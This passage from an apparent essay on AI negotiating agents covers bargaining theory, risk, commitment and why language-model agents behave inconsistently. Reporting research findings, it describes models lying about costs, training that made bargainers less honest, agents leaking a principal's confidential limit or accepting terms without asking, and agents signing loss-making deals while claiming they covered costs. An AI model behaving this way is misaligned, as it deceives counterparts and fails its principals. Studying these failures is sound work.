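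However, an average over many deals is only reliable if they do not all go wrong together. For n sales, each with variance σ² and with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the average price is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of sales grows, but the second does not. For agent B, σ² is 400, so the standard deviation of its average price over a thousand independent sales is about 0.6. With a correlation of only 0.1 between sales, it is about 6.4, and further sales would barely reduce it. A large firm might well run all its negotiations on one model with one prompt. A change to the model, or a trick that buyers share, could then affect every sale at once.

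Rare large losses are another problem. Suppose an agent gains 22 over the reservation price in 999 sales out of 1,000, but in the remaining one it agrees to a penalty clause that costs 1,000. Its average gain is about 21, so it beats an agent that always gains 20. Someone who tested the first agent on 100 sales would have a 90% chance of never seeing the loss. A firm that can absorb the loss should still choose the first agent, but a seller with savings of 500 should not.

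Hindustan Times' *Why macro trading is hard* describes an experiment in which good average returns hid this kind of risk. The investment firm Elm Wealth gave four AI models an imaginary $1m each and let them bet on American shares and bonds after seeing the news a day early. Over ten runs, Claude finished with $2.6m on average and ChatGPT with $1.5m. But none of the four predicted the direction of prices correctly more than about 60% of the time, and their average bets were between seven and 12 times their capital. A bet of 12 times capital loses all of it if prices move little more than 8% in the wrong direction, and American shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

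In a negotiation, the chance of a large loss also depends on who is on the other side, because a counterpart that discovers what triggers a rare mistake can trigger it repeatedly. When Anthropic had an agent run a small shop, employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model by now, but newer models face the same risk.

The objection also assumes that principals know how well their agents do on average. A seller whose agent settles at 65 sees a gain of 5 and never learns that the buyer would have paid 100. The Haiku users in Project Deal were in a similar position. Their problem was a lower average, and a better model would have solved it without making any agent more predictable. But someone who cares only about averages still has to forecast them, and these users' own experience did little to help them do so.

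Liu's benchmark measures losses that a principal could easily miss. It tests 17 language models in negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits, against a scripted counterpart. If an agent reveals its principal's reservation price, the counterpart offers exactly that price and refuses to move. Adding one sentence that revealed the price cut a rule-based agent's share of the available surplus from 0.70 to zero. The language models revealed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu made the counterpart harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a reservation price they have learned, so revealing it would usually do less damage in practice. But in 48% of all the agreements, the agent broke at least one duty to the principal, such as keeping its information confidential or asking before accepting certain terms. A principal who only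 counted completed deals would have recorded all of these as successes.

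## When being predictable helps or hurts a bargainer

A principal benefits when it can predict its own agent, but it does not always benefit when the counterpart can too. A seller facing a buyer's agent would like to predict the highest price the agent can pay, the policy it follows, and whether it will keep its commitments. The buyer has good reason to hide that price, reveal only parts of the policy, and prove that the agent will keep its commitments.

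### Knowing the limit and knowing the policy

If a seller with a reservation price of 60 knows that the buyer's agent will accept any price up to 100, the seller asks for 99 and waits. The buyer gets 1 of the surplus of 40.

The seller in the running example can safely ask for 99 because it knows both the buyer's limit and the agent's policy, which is to accept any price its principal can bear. Knowing the limit alone would not be enough. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who know everything about each other. The seller knows the buyer would pay 20, but the buyer still says it will not go above 16. At any price between their limits, at least one side would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it, so the limits do not settle the price.

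An agent's policy can reveal its limit. The formula-following buyer opens at 50 and reaches its reservation price of 100 in round 10. A seller who knows this rule but not the limit can reject every offer until round 10 and then collect 100. The same buyer, with β = 1, paid only 80 to a seller who came down by 5 a round. Exploitability is how much a counterpart who knows or guesses an agent's policy can gain at its expense, and here it is 20. Changing β would not help, since every version of the formula ends at the reservation price.

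Worse, a language model's policy can allow deals beyond its own limit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between models under different amounts of information, found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it with a loss, even though it had been told its own cost or value. A counterpart who discovered this habit could push the price beyond the principal's true limit unless a check in the code stopped the deal.

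However, current language models are not very good at exploiting what they know about a partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some agents their partner's preferences and found that they formed accurate beliefs about what the partner valued. Even agents without this information guessed better than chance from the conversation. But the final price depended only weakly on how much each side cared about price, and strongly on the first price anyone proposed. A principal should not rely on this weakness, because a few lines of code can exploit a known limit by demanding a price just inside it and refusing to move.

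Revealing other information does less damage than revealing a limit. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a scripted counterpart concedes up to half of the surplus to an agent that admits it has a deadline, lacks alternatives or is eager for a deal. The seller in the running example could then get up to 80, rather than the 60 it would get after revealing its limit.

### Binding an agent

Predictability can also work in the buyer's favour. Suppose the buyer's agent cannot pay more than 70, and the seller believes this. The seller does best to sell at 70 and gain 10, since refusing would gain it nothing. The buyer, who would have paid 100, gains 30.

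A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later moves that the counterpart can believe. Schelling described a buyer who gains by making one of his own options worse. A house is worth $20,000 to him, and he wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can see that.

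Schelling saw that agents suit this tactic because a principal can give them instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see them. His examples include a buyer's representative whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Software can follow such an instruction more strictly than a person would, but the seller still has to know about it. A hidden limit of 70 gives the seller no reason to lower the price, and may lose the sale.

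The seller must also believe that the principal cannot change the limit. In Schelling's example, the seller could go to the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. With a software agent, the seller could email the principal and ask for a higher limit. If the principal can raise it in a minute, the agent's firmness only moves the bargaining from the agent to its owner. (Ways to make a commitment checkable come later.)

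If both sides use the tactic, it can prevent a deal. If the buyer's agent cannot go above 70 and the seller's cannot go below 90, they cannot trade, and the surplus of 40 is lost. The table shows each side's gain, assuming two flexible agents would settle at 80.

| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent cannot go below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer 20, seller 20 | Buyer 10, seller 30 |
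| Buyer's agent cannot go above 70 | Buyer 30, seller 10 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

Each principal wants to bind its agent if the other does not, and to stay flexible if the other does. If they choose at the same time and neither can guess the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each binds its agent half the time. Binding then yields 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, while staying flexible yields 20 or 10 with equal probability, so both choices are worth 15 on average. A quarter of the negotiations fail because both agents are bound, and each side would do better, getting 20, if neither could bind its agent.

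When both bargainers try to commit themselves, timing decides who wins. Schelling considered bargainers who commit by letter, so that each may sign before the other's letter arrives. The advantage may then go to someone known to be unreachable, because no message can deter that person from committing. Two firms are in much the same position if each gives its agent a fixed limit before the agents meet.

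In practice, a bargainer can often back down from a demand, but may face embarrassment or a penalty for doing so. Vincent Crawford modelled this in 1982 by letting each side make a demand and then learn privately how much it would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports his two main results, that disagreement can occur and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if large losses from backing down are unlikely. Even weak commitments can therefore lead to disagreement, probably because a bold demand seems safe when the other side is likely to be able to back down, so both sides make one.

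Weak commitments do not always lead to conflict. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studied players who try to commit but may later turn out to be free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, all equilibria approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, which divides a surplus according to each side's bargaining power. With equal bargaining power, the price in the running example would be 80. The two models differ in what the players know and when they know it, so it matters whether a counterpart can tell a firm limit from a bluff. The principals could also agree on instructions that make a clash less harmful without leaving either side worse off, which is called a safe Pareto improvement.

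### What a secret reservation price costs

So far, both limits have been common knowledge. Now suppose that everyone knows the seller's cost is 60, but only the buyer knows what the good is worth to it. The seller knows that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, and it can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it asks for a price p, a share (100 − p)/40 of buyers will accept, so its expected gain is

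(p − 60) × (100 − p)/40

The seller's expected gain is largest at p = 80, where the seller gains 20 half the time, or 10 on average. Buyers who accept have values between 80 and 100, so they gain 10 on average, or 5 when averaged over all buyers. If every possible trade took place, the expected surplus would be 20. The remaining 5 is lost because buyers with values between 60 and 80 refuse the price, even though the seller would also gain from selling to them for less.

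If the seller could see each buyer's value, it would charge exactly that value. Every trade would take place and the full surplus of 20 would be realised, but the seller would get all of it, leaving the buyer 5 worse off than if the value had stayed private.

A buyer does not solve the problem by stating its value, because if the seller believed such statements, every buyer would claim that the good was worth 61. Language models can lie in this way. In *Who Should Know What?*, the outcome of a conversation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller depended on a false claim about cost. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training models to win more in bargaining made them stronger bargainers but less honest. Training buyer and seller together produced outcomes that favoured the seller, and the two sides' total gains fell below those of untrained models. Training agents only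 on their own profits may therefore make the information problem worse.

Proof works better than talk, and it need not hurt buyers who can choose whether to give it. Suppose a buyer can prove its value or stay silent. A buyer with a value of 70 loses nothing by proving it, since it would not have bought at 80, and the seller can offer a small discount to make the effort worthwhile. A buyer with a value of 95 stays silent. The seller infers that silent buyers have values of at least 80, but its best price for them is still 80, because a higher price would lose more in sales than it gained. The full surplus of 20 is now realised, with about 15 going to the seller and the buyers keeping the 5 they had before.

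| Arrangement | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is secret, seller names the price | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Seller sees every value | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers may prove their value | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Value is secret, buyer names the price | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the buyer offers 60, or a penny more, and the seller accepts. The buyer's secret doesn't reduce the total here, because the buyer is making the offer and already knows everything it needs.

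### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better protocol might seem able to remove the waste in general. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions none can. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible good. Each side is risk-neutral and knows its own value but not the other's. The two values are independent, each has a positive probability density over an interval, and the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Then no trading mechanism can have all three of these properties without an outside subsidy:

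- It is incentive-compatible, meaning that each side does best on average by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each side expects not to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- It is ex post efficient, meaning that the good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never when the seller values it more.

Although the theorem requires honest reports, it covers haggling in prose as well as sealed bids, as long as both sides play equilibrium strategies. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can build a mechanism that collects a report of each side's value and then makes the moves that sides with those values would have made. Neither side can gain by lying, because the moves made on its behalf are already its best response to the other side's strategy.

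It does not cover the example with a known cost of 60. There the seller's value is a single point, and the last row of the table is an efficient arrangement that needs no subsidy. The loss of 5 came from letting the seller name the price. However, if nobody can check the buyer's value, an efficient arrangement prevents the seller from charging any buyer more than about 60, because every buyer with a value above 60 must get the good and could claim a value barely above 60.

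The theorem does apply if the seller's cost is also secret and, like the buyer's value, equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out this case for values between 0 and 1. On the scale used here, the best possible mechanism trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 10. It produces an average gain of about 5.6, or 84% of the 6.7 that would result if every worthwhile trade happened. Making all those trades happen would require an average subsidy of 6.7, equal to the entire gain from them.

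One simple game reaches this optimum. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which sellers overstate their costs and buyers understate their values. A seller with a cost of 76 asks for about 80.70 and a buyer with a value of 84 offers about 79.30, so they miss a deal worth 8, even though both follow a known formula and neither makes a mistake. Publishing an agent's policy does not remove this loss if its reservation price remains secret.

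Other work limits what one should conclude from the theorem. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) showed that if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, at least half of the possible gains can be achieved despite private information. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia found that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. The theorem also assumes that neither side can prove its value, so it does not rule out efficient trade through verified disclosure.

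### When everyone's preferences are known

A known reservation price hurt the buyer in the disclosure example because the seller could make a final offer. Neither side can make a final offer in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, with no deadline, and each knows the other's preferences. A deal reached one round later is worth only a fraction d of the same deal now, and this discount factor is closer to 1 for a more patient player.

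The division follows from what each side could get by waiting. Let x be the share the seller keeps when it proposes and y the share the buyer keeps when it proposes. The buyer will accept now if it gets at least d₂y, the present worth of its own proposal next round, so the seller keeps x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

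If both discount factors are 0.9 and the seller proposes first, the seller gets 52.6% of the surplus and the buyer accepts at once, at a price of about 81. If the buyer's factor is 0.95 instead, the seller's share falls to 34.5% and the price to about 73.80. The outcome is unique, and anyone who knows the two discount factors can compute it. The seller knows that the buyer would pay 100, but the buyer keeps about half of the surplus in the first case because it can make a counter-offer.

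The result depends on the kind of cost, though. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed amount for each round. If the seller proposes first and each round costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2, the seller takes all 40. If the costs are swapped, the seller gets only 1. Here, a small and predictable difference in patience matters far more than the reservation prices.

Real negotiators rarely know each other this well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses Rubinstein's model only as a reference for how patience would divide the surplus if the buyer's type were known. In its main benchmark, which allows for private information, rational agents agree within two rounds whenever there is something to gain. Against this benchmark, more capable language models realised more of the surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. A rational benchmark therefore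 predicts a strong model's behaviour more reliably than a weak one's.

### A small chance of being inflexible

Rubinstein's players know that the other side will compromise when doing so is in its interest. Abreu and Gul (2000) removed that certainty in *Bargaining and Reputation*. In their model, each side has some chance of being an inflexible type, which always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and rejects anything less. Everyone else can pretend to be inflexible, so the bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in.

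Suppose the buyer insists on 70 and the seller on 90. Each has a 1% chance of being truly inflexible, and delay costs both sides 10% of a deal's value per day. If a flexible seller gives in now, it gains 10, so waiting a day costs it about 1. If the buyer gives in instead, the seller gains 30. Waiting is just worthwhile if the buyer gives in at a rate of 5% a day, because 5% of the extra 20 is 1. The same holds for a flexible buyer waiting for the seller to give in.

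The two sides may hold out for up to 92 days, and by then only inflexible agents are left. A flexible agent can expect to gain only 10, no more than it would have got by giving in at the start. About half of the surplus is wasted, even though each side is 99% likely to be flexible.

A stronger reputation for inflexibility helps the buyer. If the buyer's chance of being inflexible is 10% instead of 1%, the seller would be convinced after 46 days rather than 92. In equilibrium, both sides must become convinced at the same moment that the other is inflexible, so the seller has to make up the difference by giving in immediately with a probability of 90%. This raises the buyer's expected gain from 10 to 28, even if the buyer is actually flexible, as long as the seller cannot tell it apart from inflexible agents.

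Demanding more weakens a bargainer in this model. If each side again has a 1% chance of being inflexible, but the buyer insists on paying 75 instead of 70, the seller loses less by giving in and does so at once with a probability of about 78%. The buyer's expected gain is nearly 22, more than twice what it could expect by insisting on 70. Abreu and Gul state the general result formally: a player's strength rises with its own chance of being inflexible and with the other side's impatience, and falls with the size of its demand.

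This also helps to explain why delay disappears in their model as inflexible types become very rare. If the range of possible demands is wide enough, players choose moderate ones, and each player's gain ends up inversely proportional to their impatience. A seller twice as impatient as the buyer would get a third of the surplus, so the price would be about 73.30.

People seem to bargain somewhat like this. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory with obstinate players included and found that human subjects imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts. Software could make the effect stronger, because some agents really are inflexible, with code that blocks any price beyond a fixed limit. A flexible agent could profit from looking like one of these agents if it meets the same counterparts.

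### The case for being unpredictable

Sometimes a bargainer wants its next move to be a surprise. Suppose a seller can gain an extra 10 by falsely claiming that its costs have risen. If the buyer's agent checks the claim and finds it false, the seller loses the sale and the 20 it would have gained. On average, the seller benefits from lying only if the agent checks fewer than a third of claims. Checking a random half of claims therefore deters lying, but checking every second claim does not, because the seller can predict which claims will go unchecked and lie about those. Schelling noted that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, protects them from bribes and threats for a similar reason.

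Randomness can also make a threat less risky for the side that makes it. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, and the seller's cost is 60 with a probability of 70% and 75 otherwise. The buyer's agent offers 70 and threatens to walk away if the seller refuses. If the agent always carries out the threat, the buyer gains 30 when the cost is 60 and nothing when it is 75, an average of 21. If the agent instead walks away with a probability of just over two-thirds and otherwise pays 90, a seller with a cost of 60 still accepts 70, because a sure gain of 10 beats a chance of just under one-third of gaining 30. A seller with a cost of 75 still refuses, but the agent now buys from it at 90 almost a third of the time. This raises the buyer's average gain to about 22 and reduces lost sales from 30% to about 20%. Schelling analysed threats of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and concluded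 that the best probability of carrying out the threat is the lowest one that still persuades.

Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Normally, if a bargainer says it *may* walk away, the other side will expect it to choose the less painful option, because it still has the choice. The threat becomes believable if the bargainer does not fully control the decision. Schelling's main example was a crisis between nuclear powers, which could set off a war that neither had decided to start. An agent built on a language model might seem to fit this description well, since its principal cannot be sure what it will do under pressure.

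The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a risk of breakdown influences the seller only if the seller knows about it and can reduce it by asking for less. An agent that breaks off talks because of an oddly worded greeting loses deals without giving the seller any reason to lower its price.

Even a well-designed risk of breakdown is expensive. If the formula-following buyer that raises its offer by 5 a round until it reaches 100 also has a 20% chance of withdrawing after each rejected offer, the seller no longer gains by waiting for 100. When the buyer offers 80, the seller gains 20 by accepting. Waiting one more round gives it an 80% chance of gaining 25, which is also worth 20. But by the time the buyer offers 80, the seller will have rejected six offers, from 50 to 75, and about 74% of negotiations will have broken down, so the buyer's average gain is only about 5.2. If the buyer could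 prove that it would never pay more than 80, it could expect to gain 20 every time.

In the two examples where randomness worked, the buyer could publish its odds as long as it kept each draw secret. Knowing that the buyer checks a random half of all claims doesn't help a seller cheat, and the threat to walk away works only if the seller knows how likely the buyer is to do it.

An agent can hide its reservation price without acting randomly. If a buyer's agent always opens at 50 and stops at 70, however much more the buyer could pay, its behaviour is easy to forecast, but a seller can't tell from its offers whether the buyer's true limit is 75 or 100. The agent will miss some deals with sellers whose costs are above 70, and the buyer has to weigh that loss against lower prices on other deals.

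### What each side would choose

A self-interested buyer would hide a high reservation price and prove a low one. It would want the seller to believe that it won't pay more than 70, but not to know that it gives in at a deadline. It would also want a reputation for keeping its promises, even if it sometimes hoped to break them.

Promises matter because a deal is worth less to a counterpart who doubts that it will be carried out. Suppose the seller delivers first and believes there is a 25% chance that the buyer will not pay. To cover its cost of 60 on average, the seller then needs a price of at least 80. The range of acceptable prices shrinks from 60–100 to 80–100, which also hurts an honest buyer who cannot prove its honesty. Both sides would choose to make payment and delivery predictable. They would disagree about threats, because the seller's only gain from learning that the buyer's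 refusal to go above 70 is genuine is avoiding a pointless fight.

The two sides would also agree to give up some of their own tactics. In the game with limits of 70 and 90, each could expect 15 when both were able to bind their agents, and 20 when neither was. But each would then be tempted to bind its own agent in secret, so a marketplace or another third party would have to enforce the agreement.

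They could also agree to disclosure if they first settled how to use it. Suppose two firms are writing rules for a year of purchases, before either knows what any particular item will be worth to the buyer. The buyer's agent will prove its value each time, and the seller's agent must set a price that gives the seller 55% of the surplus. The seller can then expect 11 from each negotiation and the buyer 9, compared with 10 and 5 if the buyer keeps its values secret and the seller names the price. The rule must bind the seller, which would otherwise charge 100 once it had seen a value of 100. The firms also have to agree before the buyer learns its value. A buyer that already knew its value was 100 would refuse to sign, because it would gain 20 from the seller's usual price of 80 and only 18 under the rule.

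## Why the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next

A principal can choose how predictable to be only if it controls what its agent does, which is difficult with a language model. A seller's agent may sell to one buyer for 75 and to another for 90, even though both sent exactly the same messages. The counterpart causes some of the variation in prices, but much of it arises inside the agent. The usual remedy, setting the model's "temperature" to zero, removes only part of it.

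### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every possible token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. A token with score zᵢ has the probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering T favours the tokens with the highest scores, and at zero the model always picks the top one.

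Suppose a seller's agent, at a temperature of 1, has a 50% probability of asking for 80, a 30% probability of asking for 85 and a 20% probability of asking for 90. At 0.5, these probabilities become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. At zero, it always asks for 80. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero removes the variation, but it also lowers the average asking price from 83.50 to 80, because the most likely price was below the average.

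Sampling makes an agent's behaviour vary even when the context is the same, as with agent B, which sells at either 60 or 100. Setting the temperature to zero can at best turn B into something like agent C, whose price still depends on the buyer's greeting.

| Cause | Kind of variance | Would temperature zero remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of words | Within a context | Almost entirely |
| Wording and framing | Between contexts | No |
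| Length of the dialogue | Both | Only what begins with sampling |
| Goals the prompt leaves out | Both | Only what begins with sampling |
| Silent model updates | Between versions of the model | No |
| Scaffold code | Between versions of the code, or within a context if software fails at random | No |

Even at temperature zero, a hosted model may give different outputs for the same input. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change how the computer rounds its calculations, which may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Some models, such as GPT-5.2, do not let users set a temperature at all, as Andric (2026) found in *Diversity Without Fidelity*. With a model that did allow it, Andric tried 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and the negotiations ended the same way at each setting.

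*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives a rough idea of how much an agent's behaviour still varies when an observer knows the situation. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with copies of themselves over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The 16 situations differed in demand, in who moved first and in how heavily the prompts penalised each side for delay. Each model played each situation 15 times at a temperature of 1.

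Those three factors, together with the model's tier (flagship, mid-range or older baseline), explained only about 15% of the variance in the buyer's share of the surplus. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the exact model would explain about another 17%. The remaining two-thirds is an upper limit on run-to-run variation, since it also includes differences in how each model responds to a given situation.

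### Wording and context

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the sale of a house 100 times, with the same model on both sides. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models had a median price of $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole $10,000 surplus, and the other two had medians of $226,300 and $228,500. The middle half of each model's prices fell within a range $1,400 to $2,000 wide, or up to a fifth of the surplus, which was slightly more than the spread among people.

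The prices moved much further when the prompt changed. Shah and her co-authors wrote six versions in which one or both sides had a strong or weak position, and ran each with and without a description of the house and of recent sales nearby. In one version, where the buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry, the median price between two copies of o4-mini was $235,000 with the description and $225,000 without it. In the running example, this would be the difference between 100 and 60. The description did not change either side's limit. The nearby sales, at about $125 per square foot, implied a price of about $230,000.

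GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, had a median of $225,000 in 11 of the 12 combinations, even when the seller was in the stronger position. However, the buyer's prompts for this part of the experiment named $225,000 as a target, so an agent that settled there may have been following its instructions.

To describe how the agents conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

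Here y is the offer at turn x, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. d is the centre of the offers, b is half the distance they cover, a sets the speed of the change, and c sets its timing. Unlike the one-parameter formula that Faratin and his co-authors used, this curve can describe a bargainer who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. It also gives a rigidity index, which is near 1 if the concessions come in one short burst and near 0 if they are steady.

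With the description, GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid in a strong position (0.71) than in a weak one (0.54). Without the description, the pattern reversed, with 0.24 in the strong position and 0.74 in the weak one, so an observer who had learned the first pattern would have made the wrong forecast. But the prices are stronger evidence than the curves, because the basic negotiations lasted only about five or six turns, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of so few offers.

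The effect of letting agents talk also depends on the model. In the basic house sale, medians differed by no more than $500 between free conversation and exchanging only numbers. In the supply-chain game, removing conversation raised the buyer's share from 40% to 64% when both sides used GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it from 51% to 46% with Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A principal therefore can't assume that a restriction that steadies one agent will steady another.

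This kind of variance would remain even at temperature zero. The agent would always give the same reply to the same prompt, but its replies to two different prompts could still differ widely.

### How small differences grow

Every message becomes part of the input for the next one, so one randomly chosen word can change the rest of the negotiation. If each message has a 90% chance of matching the corresponding message in another run, the chance that ten in a row match is about 35%. In Yagubyan's tests of agents doing office work, when runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two steps 60% of the time.

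Early differences can also persist to the end of a negotiation. When buyers opened in the supply-chain game, the correlation between their first proposed payment and the final payment was 0.69 if demand was high and 0.63 if it was low. Squaring these figures suggests that the opening accounted for about 40% to 47% of the variation in the final payment, although the model and the stated cost of delay would have influenced both payments.

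It is less clear whether a long dialogue also makes an agent more error-prone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests testing this by tracking errors as the history grows, but its results don't show that longer negotiations are worse. Flagship models averaged 3.25 rounds and baseline models 2.75, yet the flagships made fewer costly mistakes.

At temperature zero, a dialogue would repeat only if the counterpart also wrote exactly the same messages. One extra comma could change the agent's later replies.

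### What the prompt leaves out

If a user asks only for a good price, the agent has to decide whether 75 today is better than 85 next week, and its decision may vary between runs. Yagubyan included four deliberately vague tasks, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings. The similarity of the details that agents entered was 0.52 on these tasks, compared with 0.72 on clearer ones. Changing the model had a smaller effect.

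In the office tasks, differences in such details were not significantly related to success, probably because a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice". In a negotiation, one of the details is the price, so the same amount of variation could be expensive.

A negotiator's prompt can easily omit the fact that delay reduces a deal's value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared prompts in which each extra round reduced the value by 10% with prompts that mentioned no such reduction. Without it, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.4 to 4.0 rounds. The buyer's share rose from 20% to 45% when both sides used GPT-4o-mini but hardly changed with GPT-5.2, so two models can respond very differently to the same omission. The second version also removed the reduction itself, so the agents in it lost nothing by delaying.

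If sampling determines how an agent fills a gap in its instructions, setting the temperature to zero will make it fill the gap the same way each time, though perhaps not as the principal would have wanted. Lowering the temperature won't help if the wording or the choice of model determines how the agent fills the gap.

Stating a goal doesn't guarantee the agent will achieve it. Agents in the supply-chain game had instructions never to accept a loss, yet 19.2% of the baseline models' agreements lost money for at least one side. GPT-4o-mini had the worst rate, at 36.2%. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for goods it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and reasoned that this left a small profit. In another, a seller asked for $900 for goods that cost $1,350 to produce, and told the buyer this covered its costs. Sampling may determine how often such errors occur, but at temperature zero,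 an agent whose most likely answer is wrong would make the same mistake every time.

The mid-range models signed loss-making contracts in 0.6% of agreements, and the flagships in none of 720. But a true rate of 0.4% would still produce no failures in 720 agreements about one time in 18, and at that rate a firm with 100,000 suppliers would have about 400 loss-making contracts. An agent's clean record against copies of itself also doesn't guarantee how it will do against other agents. When flagships from different companies bargained with each other, three of 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

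The experiment's theoretical benchmark helps to separate these failures from ordinary haggling. It is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and rationally updates them after seeing the other's moves. Rational agents would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. The models still realised 95.4% of the available surplus before subtracting losses from delay. Most of them bargained too slowly, while a few failed because they could not do the arithmetic.

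### Updates and scaffold code

A provider can change a model without changing its name, so an agent may start to behave differently while its prompt and code stay the same. The principal would see a difference between one month's deals and the next, and lowering the temperature would not prevent it. There is little direct evidence of this from negotiations. Andric collected results in April and July 2026 and found that the rate of agreement was stable, while finer measures, such as the mix of moves, shifted somewhat. We can't tell from that comparison whether the shift came from a model update, chance or other changes between the two batches.

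Andric's evidence on scaffolds is much stronger. In his experiments, five agents, one of them a regulator, negotiated a new rule for up to 15 turns. Two scenarios were versions of a negotiation over limits on banks' trading, and the third was about emergency electricity cuts. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and added a short explanation. If the agents had not agreed by the end, the regulator decided.

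Andric ran models from four families 15 times in each scenario and setting. Without notes, only 1 of 315 negotiations ended in agreement. When the scaffold made each agent keep private notes under five headings, including concessions made, concessions received and open issues, 141 of 180 did. In further tests with one of the models, free-form notes did not help, and neither did a ready-made summary of who had softened and how much time was left. A counterpart could not see any of these changes to the scaffold, including the one that made agreement the usual result.

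Scaffolds can also make a failure look like consistent behaviour. Andric's code recorded "oppose" whenever it could not read a model's reply. In one batch, a provider's service failed on every turn, so the code recorded all 15 negotiations as ending without agreement, the same result that working models had produced. Andric discarded the batch and ran it again.

### Repeatable agents that never agree

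GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched on, chose "counter" on all 225 turns in every scenario, even though details such as the level of public attention varied between runs. Measured by entropy, its behaviour is as predictable as that of agent A, which always sells at 80, but unlike A, GPT-5.2 never made a deal.

In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2, also with reasoning switched on, followed a different sequence of moves in each of its 15 runs, and at least one agent softened its position in 93% of them. But these negotiations all ended without agreement too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of the moves was 0.54 for DeepSeek and 0 for GPT-5.2, while the entropy of the endings was 0 for both. An observer could forecast the ending equally well for both models, but would struggle to forecast DeepSeek's next move.

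Andric also tested simple hand-coded policies in one of the banking scenarios. The most successful was similar to the concession formulas of the 1990s, in which an agent becomes more likely to concede as the deadline approaches.

| Hand-coded policy | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Concedes more often as time runs out | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 |
| Supports a deal after seeing enough concessions | 7 |
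| Concedes mainly in response to others | 0 |
| Never concedes | 0 |

A little randomness barely hurt these agents' results. Whether an agent would concede without waiting for someone else to go first mattered more. GPT-5.2 behaved like the policy that never concedes, and Andric likens DeepSeek to the policy that responds to others, because it softened its position but never closed a deal.

This does not prove that the language models bargained badly. Andric was testing whether models can stand in for people in simulations, so he gave the outcomes no monetary value. A party that expects a favourable ruling may also be right to hold out for one. In addition, the code counted a compromise only if at least 30% of the last ten moves were explicit concessions, from two or more agents. The hand-coded agents that succeeded made such moves without considering the terms. Their results show that agreement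 was possible under the rules, but not that it would have been better for anyone.

The deadlock also seems to depend on the setting. In the supply-chain game, two copies of GPT-5.2 reached agreement in all 240 negotiations. That game had two sides and clear profits, and neither side could gain by failing to agree. A principal who had read only one of the two papers would have expected the model to settle every time or never, depending on which paper it was.

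### Are stronger models more consistent?

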